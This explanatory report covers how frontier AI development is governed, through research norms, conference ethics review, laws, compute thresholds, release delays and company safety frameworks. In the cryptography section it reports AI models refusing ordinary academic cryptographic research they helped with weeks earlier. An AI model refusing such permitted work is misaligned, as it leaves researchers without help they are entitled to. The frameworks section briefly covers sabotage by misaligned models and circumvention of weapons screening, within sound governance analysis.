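# How AI research and development is governed: self-regulation, research norms, government oversight and what adequate oversight would require

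## What is governed, and what it means to slow or steer it

Norms, company policies, voluntary agreements and laws govern artificial intelligence (AI) research and development by influencing which AI systems people build, how they test them and when they let others use them. Most of this governance concerns a few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, build general-purpose models that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few others have the computing power and staff to compete with them.

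Rules for these models are recent. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT introduced them to the general public, OpenAI called for governments to license the most powerful ones, the European Union revised its draft AI Act to cover them, and governments met in Britain for an AI Safety Summit. The politics have since changed. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US federal government opposes state regulation of frontier AI, that states are legislating anyway, and that international summits now deal mostly with sovereignty, investment and adoption.

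### The stages of a model's life

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is a neural network with a vast number of numerical settings, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. American statutes repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The usual abbreviation, FLOPs, refers here to this total, though readers often mistake it for a speed per second.

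An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare how often each group succeeds. If, hypothetically, 10 in 100 succeed without the model and 30 in 100 succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate and the developer must decide how to respond. Some developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which results require which safeguards, or a halt.

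Rules can apply at five stages: research and publication, training, internal deployment, release, and use after release. Much of the progress in AI comes from research, though it can seem too remote from any danger to regulate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had come to dominate the growth in model capabilities, according to a report on his post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A method that one laboratory publishes lowers the cost of every other laboratory's next model.

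*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) divides training into two parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for good results, and it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The distinction matters for rules about training because capability can rise a long way through reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but 机器之心 reports that GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on the capability scale that Anthropic uses.

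Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff and the company's own AI agents use the model, partly to build the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development and that outsiders cannot see this happening.

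Release is the stage the public notices. A developer can sell access to a model that stays on its own servers, or it can publish the weights, after which nobody can recall the copies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five companies to test their models before release. Once a model is in use, rules mostly concern incidents. California gives a developer 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Governments can also intervene abruptly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export-control directive blocked access to its Fable and Mythos models for anyone who was not a US citizen.

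### Who writes the rules

Self-regulation means that an industry or a company writes, applies and enforces its own rules. Examples include safety frameworks and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024. Under co-regulation, companies write or help write the detailed rules, and a public authority requires, checks or enforces them. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes broad duties on developers of the largest models, who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. It leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which was drafted with heavy input from industry. Binding laws, such as California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315, apply whether or not a company agrees.

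However, whether a rule is legally binding is a poor guide to how strict it is. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to have and publish a safety framework, but the developers write it themselves. A more demanding California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that passed mirror what companies already do.

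### Slowing and steering

A mechanism slows AI development if a capability arrives later than it would have without the mechanism. It steers development if it changes what developers build, or how safely they build it, whether or not anything arrives later. If a developer adds a filter because an evaluation shows that its model is too helpful with pathogens, the evaluation has steered development. If the developer also delays the release by a month to finish the filter, the evaluation has slowed development in a limited way, because the public gets the model a month later. A duty to publish a document that the company was going to publish anyway does neither. Nobody can observe what developers would have done without a mechanism, so any judgment about whether it slowed or steered them involves some guesswork.

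The idea of steering technology predates the present AI industry. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) doubted that anyone could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He argued that people can still influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He called this policy differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that would mean developing vaccines, sensors and protective gear first, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

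In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues turned this into a principle for governments, funders and companies. They distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing: defensive technologies, which protect against a harm; safety technologies, which make a risky technology less risky; and substitutes, which do the same job at lower risk, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea and goes a little further, since it mentions delaying "or halting" the technologies that increase risk.

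The principle does not settle which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom himself thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should be developed early. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Many people who now want to slow AI use his concept to reach the opposite conclusion. He was also pessimistic about bans only for technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Training a frontier AI model takes very large data centres, so frontier AI may be easier to restrain than those technologies, at least while that remains true.

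### The Collingridge dilemma

To delay one technology and advance another, people must foresee their effects and have the means to intervene. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the first half of his formula: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive, because businesses and habits have grown up around the technology and many people have an interest in keeping it.

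The record of controlling technology is better than this dilemma, taken literally, would suggest. Edward Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed some forty years of cases and found several kinds in which the dilemma is less severe. Sometimes the technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar, as with most air pollution. Nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to understand, but the risk is confined to a limited number of facilities with competent operators, and regulators could build precaution into the equipment and routines. Risky scientific research can be easier still to restrain, because public funders set conditions and the researchers know one another. Biologists paused the first experiments in recombinant DNA in the 1970s, and the US government later halted funding for work that made dangerous viruses more transmissible.

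Parson considered AI a hard case because it is weakly defined, with one name covering many different activities. He warned that rules for such technologies tend to catch the wrong targets or to be easy to evade through small changes. He wrote before today's frontier models existed, and their arrival has helped in one respect, because a few companies training huge models in huge data centres are more like aviation than like "AI" in general. Lawmakers have used this to define what they regulate by training compute. S.B. 53 applies above 10^26 operations, and only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's heavier duties start at 10^25, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models.

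Parson's warning applies to these thresholds too. CSIS reports that in May 2026 a public database of estimates listed three models above 10^26 operations, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5. DeepSeek-R1, a cheap Chinese model well below that threshold, had already scored 139.7 against GPT-4.5's 137.6 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Then in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that the count includes reinforcement learning and saw the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold, since Anthropic said only "most". That seems right, but the threshold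 still misses most of a leading developer's releases that year. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25.

Internal deployment also changes the dilemma. Collingridge assumed that knowledge of a technology's effects comes with wide use. A frontier developer now runs its models on real work for weeks or months before anyone outside the company uses them. In that time it can learn a good deal about what a model does, though not how millions of outside users will behave. So some of the knowledge that regulators lack early on already exists, but only the company has it.

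### Five tests for a mechanism

Whether a norm, pledge or law slows or steers anything depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does it make a developer do what it would not have done anyway?
2. Which developers and which stages does it cover?
3. Can anyone detect a breach?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Does the mechanism survive competition?

A mechanism can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. S.B. 53 is legally binding, but on outside audits it requires only that a developer disclose whether it used one. A company that used none can comply by saying so, so the law fails on the first question. Illinois made the outside evaluation itself mandatory.

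Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but outsiders learn about a training run or a model in internal use only if the company reports it, an employee speaks up or an inspector has access. Without one of these, they have little reason to trust a promise about those stages. Anthropic says it plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge risks criticism and perhaps the loss of customers. A statute can add a penalty, but the penalty matters only if it is large compared with the gain from breaking the law and the authority is likely to impose it. Measures that take time are hardest to sustain under competition, because a developer that waits while its rivals do not may fall behind. In the usual model of a race between firms, that risk puts developers under pressure to cut safety work instead.

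### What a three-month delay is worth

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Epoch AI's index, which combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best released models had gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year.

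Suppose that every developer finishes its models on schedule but holds each one back for three months. At a rate of 14 points a year, the public frontier (the score of the best released model) sits 3.5 points lower than it otherwise would. The gap does not grow, because after the first three months releases resume at the old rate and follow the same trend line three months later.

Delaying a model's release does not slow development inside the company if training continues. The gap between internal and public models can be large even without a mandatory delay. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which uses a different scale, its best released model in November 2026 scored 179.4. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model from September had reached 181.8 and that the company's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3. A rule that applies only at release would not stop the company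 from using that internal model to develop its successor.

A delay in training has a wider effect, because it holds back the models a company uses internally as well as those it releases. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. At the trend rate, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points. This is an upper estimate, because reinforcement learning can keep improving the company's existing models.

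Now let only one developer wait. Take three developers of equal ability whose models all improve by 14 points a year and who release at the same time. The best released model belongs to whoever delayed least, so the frontier falls back by

14 × (the shortest delay among the three, in years).

If all three developers wait three months, the frontier ends up 3.5 points below its trend. If any of them does not wait, the shortest delay is zero and so is the effect. Staggered releases change this only slightly. Suppose the three take turns, with one release a month, each about 1.2 points above the last. When one developer misses its turn, the frontier stands still for a month, and then the next developer's release brings it back to its trend. Averaged over three months, the loss is about 0.4 points. The developer that waited has gained three months to test and repair its own model, which may be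 well worth having, but this counts as steering development rather than slowing it.

Developers differ in capability, and a delay by the leader can set the public frontier back by at most its lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 took the record in June with 162.5. Had Anthropic held Fable 5 back for three months, the public frontier would have been 0.8 points lower, which is less than the uncertainty in either score. The same limit applies to a joint delay that includes only American developers. The best Chinese model that summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.3, about 5 points behind Fable 5, or a little over four months of progress. If Chinese developers kept up their own pace, a three-month joint American delay would set the public frontier back by the full three months, but a year-long delay would set it back by no more than four or five.

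These figures are less precise than they look. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale of AI capability guarantees that one point always means the same amount of improvement, the way one degree always means the same change in temperature. A general index can also hide a big lead in one dangerous skill. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Holding back a model like that may matter far more than its index score suggests.

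The rate of 14 points a year is not constant either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's measure of pretraining progress had been improving about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. The index had not sped up nearly as much, but if it does, each month of delay will correspond to more points. The trend is also too noisy to show whether anyone has kept their promises. For early December 2026, Epoch AI projected that the next record-setting model would score between 165 and 175 points. That range covers more than eight months of progress at the trend rate, so a three-month delay would not be detectable.

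## Norms within the research community

Computer scientists wrote rules for their own conduct decades before any legislature took an interest in frontier models. Professional societies, universities, funders and conferences apply these rules, nearly always at the stage of research and publication. These bodies can withhold things such as grants or places on a conference programme, but they cannot fine anyone, so their rules have force only over people who need what they offer. That usually includes university researchers, but not companies that train models with their investors' money and announce them on their own websites.

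### Codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, asks members in its code to avoid harm and serve the public good. When the ACM revised the code in 2018, it replaced "moral imperatives" with "ethical principles" because, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, the code offers aspirational guidance rather than rigid rules. The heaviest penalty for violating the code is expulsion, and nobody needs to be a member to write software or train a model.

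*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects developers' decisions. In the study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical problem. The researchers told one group to consider the code and found no effect on its answers compared with those of a control group.

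The test measured only what people said they would do, shortly after reading the code, and 168 participants are too few to rule out a small effect. A code might also work more slowly, through teaching, or by giving employees something to cite when they refuse an order. The same data weakly suggest that news stories work better. According to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises research on software engineering, participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. That result rests on very few people, and those who follow such stories may care more about ethics to begin with.

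### The limits of university ethics boards

American universities already have institutional review boards, committees that can stop a study before it starts. They were created in response to scandals in medical research, above all the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Federal rules therefore focus the boards on protecting human subjects, meaning living people whom a researcher studies directly or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Training a model on public text often involves no human subjects in this sense, so the boards don't review it.

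Even when a board reviews a project, the federal rules say it should not count the long-range effects of applying the resulting knowledge as risks of the research. The board can ask how a researcher recruited and paid the people who posed for a set of face photographs, but it has no say over whether police might use a system built with those photographs to track protesters. Companies that take no federal research money are mostly outside the rules.

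### Review tied to funding

Bernstein and colleagues designed a process at Stanford University to fill this gap and described it in *ESR* (2021). Researchers who applied to one of the university's AI grant programmes had to write down the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel from several disciplines read the statement and could ask for changes, and the university released no money until the researchers had completed the process. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns were harms to minority groups, a lack of diverse voices in the research plan, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

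These are the researchers' own reports, with no comparison group, so the true effect could be smaller. The timing is still an advantage, because researchers who have not yet collected data can easily change their plans. Most funders make less use of this opportunity. The US National Science Foundation judges applications partly on their "broader impacts", but Prunkl and colleagues point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that funders mostly word such criteria in terms of public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to volunteer possible harms.

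### Conference review

Machine learning researchers build their careers on papers at a few conferences, chiefly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample of 300 statements by how specific and certain they were and which harms and benefits they covered, from bias and privacy to jobs and the environment. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements and compared how researchers in different fields, countries and types of institution had engaged with the requirement. Both studies examined what researchers wrote, so neither could show whether writing the statements had changed any research. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist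 after one year.

Under its current code of ethics, NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, expects safeguards on the release of models with a high risk of misuse, and reserves the right to reject papers that violate the code. However, in its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". Ordinary reviewers and chairs flag papers, ethics reviewers advise on them, and the programme committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. ICML also asks for an impact statement. Its paper template has offered a stock sentence for researchers who see nothing that needs highlighting, but its 2025 guidance told those who used copyrighted material to address the issue in the statement.

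The best evidence on whether such reviews change research comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). The team studied ICLR, which publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions, they found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for ethics. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn, and the team traced 446 to a later public version. They then compared each later version with the original submission on the point the reviewer had raised.

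| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Of the 76 papers with real changes, some removed personal identifiers, added safety evaluations or restricted access to data. Nishi and colleagues read 25 review histories more closely and found researchers who made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. The new reviewers at the next conference may never learn of the earlier flag. Nishi and colleagues therefore want researchers to disclose past flags when they resubmit, and want a first ethics review to take place before the experiments are done, much as it does at Stanford.

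The 17% figure could overstate or understate the effect of flags. Some of the 76 might have made the changes anyway. But the study leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, and the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, where reviewers kept their leverage to the end. Still, most researchers who could ignore a flag did so.

Checklists work no better. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. For 53% of main-track papers, the researchers did not claim to have discussed potential risks. When researchers had to explain a "no" answer, 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. Answers contradicted one another in 281 of 1,809 main-track checklists. An earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which Jinnath and Zhao cite, found that papers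 with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, so researchers have a reason to answer "yes" whatever they have done.

Security researchers work under firmer rules. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, compared the 2026 requirements of six security conferences and found that all six can reject a paper that doesn't comply. But only USENIX Security always requires researchers to describe how they reduced the harms, and none of the six always requires them to discuss misuse.

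### When publication helps the defenders

A researcher with a dangerous result can also publish it late, in part or not at all. Security researchers customarily report a software flaw to the program's maker in private and publish the details once users can install a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against adopting this custom without checking that it fits. Publication favours defenders if an adequate defence exists, and it gives attackers little if they would have made the discovery anyway. Software flaws can usually be fixed, but there may be no adequate defence against an easy way to produce convincing lies, because a software update can't stop people from being deceived.

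A made-up example shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose defenders need 18 months to replace a weak system, and attackers would need 12 months to find the weakness on their own. If the discoverer publishes everything today, attackers have up to 18 months to exploit it. If the discoverer warns the defenders but keeps the method secret, attackers have 6 months. But if attackers would find the weakness within a month, secrecy gains at most that month, and defenders who cannot see the problem could easily lose more time than that by acting more slowly.

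In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in plausible prose, but published only a small version, citing the risk of fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. During those nine months, OpenAI studied misuse and detection with outside researchers, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI had chosen the delay alone and could not bind other researchers to it. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

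OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019 did not slow research on language models, but it changed how the company released them. The following year OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 private and sold access to the model. This was safer than publishing the weights and also more profitable, which probably explains why the practice lasted. Companies now make release decisions under their own safety frameworks.

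### The cryptography findings of 2026

Cryptography looks more like the software case, because a defence exists. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Standards bodies have therefore approved "post-quantum" replacements based on different problems, and organisations are slowly switching to them.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with an AI model, one on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication carried little risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was choosing new ones anyway.

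On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards.

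Secrecy caused problems within days. Neither the companies nor the government said which standards were affected or how badly the weaknesses damaged them. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how dire speculation filled the gap. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency prices plunged that week as investors tried to make sense of the warnings. It is also unclear how long secrecy can last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, although they did not disclose whether these were the same ones, and a third party could do the same.

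A separate dispute concerns whether to slow the research itself. According to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Barrett (2026) wrote on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, disputed reports of such a request.

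Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues against a pause. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, but distinguishes this from slowing discovery. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

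 A pause would reduce the risk that someone steals the American results, but defenders would lose the early warning that those results give them.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement but also announced safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards can slow everyone outside the companies. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, reports that AI models have begun refusing to help his academic colleagues with ordinary cryptographic research they would have helped with weeks earlier. He considers the safety concerns legitimate but fears that the restrictions could strangle independent research. In this case, two companies and a government decided how far to apply the custom of open scrutiny that university cryptographers had built.

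### Asilomar, 1975

People who want AI researchers to restrain themselves often point to the biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments. They worried, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow the pause.

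The participants replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier the experiment, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They advised against the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines and made them a condition of its funding. Researchers who broke the rules could lose NIH grants, as Martin Cline did after he tested a genetic treatment on patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

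Asilomar slowed some experiments for a while and steered the field for much longer, but under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. Frontier AI partly meets this condition, since only a few companies train the largest models, but thousands of groups around the world work on the underlying methods. The biologists also depended on public money, so one agency could enforce the rules, whereas private investors and customers pay for frontier models. Commercial pressure was slight in 1975; Genentech, which led the way in selling the technology, was founded the following year. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in public institutions had been able to speak freely in the 1970s, and that many now worked for companies where commercial considerations came first.

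The biologists also knew how to build a sealed laboratory, so they could end their pause once they had agreed on precautions. AI researchers have no equally trusted way to contain a highly capable model.

### The 2023 pause letter

Anyone can publish an open letter about any stage of AI development without an institution's backing, but the only penalty for ignoring one is embarrassment. Laboratory staff published one in 2026, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the best-known example in March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The signatories, eventually more than 30,000, included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur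 Elon Musk.

No major laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as OpenAI's existing plan and criticised the letter. Google was training its Gemini models by May. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July and released its first model in November.

The letter fails most of the tests for a mechanism. It called for a verifiable pause but named no inspector and no measure of a model's power, and it gave laboratories no assurance that their rivals would stop too. It may have had more effect on politics. In April 2023 a group of European lawmakers working on the AI Act responded to it by calling for a world summit on AI. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics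 and nuclear war, though it committed them to nothing. ChatGPT's sudden success had already alarmed many politicians, so nobody can say how much of this the letter caused.

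## Companies' own safety frameworks

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no published policy on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, December 2025) compares twelve of these safety frameworks. They cover training, internal deployment and release, which conferences and funders do little to govern. However, each company writes its own framework and mostly judges for itself whether it has complied.

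### How a framework works

A company first names a severe harm that its models might help cause, such as a biological attack. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely, and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, or the tests cannot rule this out, the company adds safeguards, some to protect the weights from theft and others to limit what users can get the model to do. Senior staff then decide whether to release the model, and the company publishes some account of the tests and safeguards.

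METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
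| Evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Before the 2026 revisions, METR found that all twelve companies explained how they might update their frameworks, but only eight said when they would stop developing a model.

Thorough testing is the element most often missing, and a carelessly tested model looks safer than it is. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the first year under its framework. Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. A persistent user might have got the model to do more than the testers did, though Anthropic thought the omissions made little difference to the results.

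### The threshold for biological weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July. Its first threshold concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic technical background.

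To test for this, Anthropic has run novice trials of the kind the Frontier Model Forum describes. It also tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and gave the model a public set of biology questions. These tests measure the risk only indirectly, because nobody can let novices try to build a weapon. Anthropic also attaches no number to "significantly", so two experts could disagree about whether the same result crosses the threshold.

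In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, so it released the model with a stronger set of protections called ASL-3. Separate AI models screen questions and answers for help with weapons, though trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the screening. It tightened security against theft of the model's weights as well. Under the current policy, it promises to keep these protections or better ones for any model above the threshold.

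A second threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. For this threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry as a whole, but does not promise to meet that standard itself. The recommended standard is security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand state hackers.

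Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is useful because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any model crossing the threshold. Google also uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI.

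### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. A "misaligned" model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Thresholds for known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
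| Models used inside the company | Published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research | Safeguards during development if a model is at the Critical level | Covered since a recent update |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group | Launch Review forum |

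At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive decide whether to go ahead, and the policy leaves open what happens if they disagree. After they decide, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission. They need advance approval from both bodies only if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

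OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026), but the Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the company's new governance section thin. The people who stand to gain most commercially from a release therefore have a large part in approving it. The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have promised board committees, which might add a check.

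The rules for internal deployment are weaker than those for release. Anthropic's 30 days begin when it concludes that a model already in internal use poses much greater risks, so staff and AI agents may have used the model for some time before outsiders learn of it. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but argued that it is a weak commitment because OpenAI rarely states how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

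### The promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's framework as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them.

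Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

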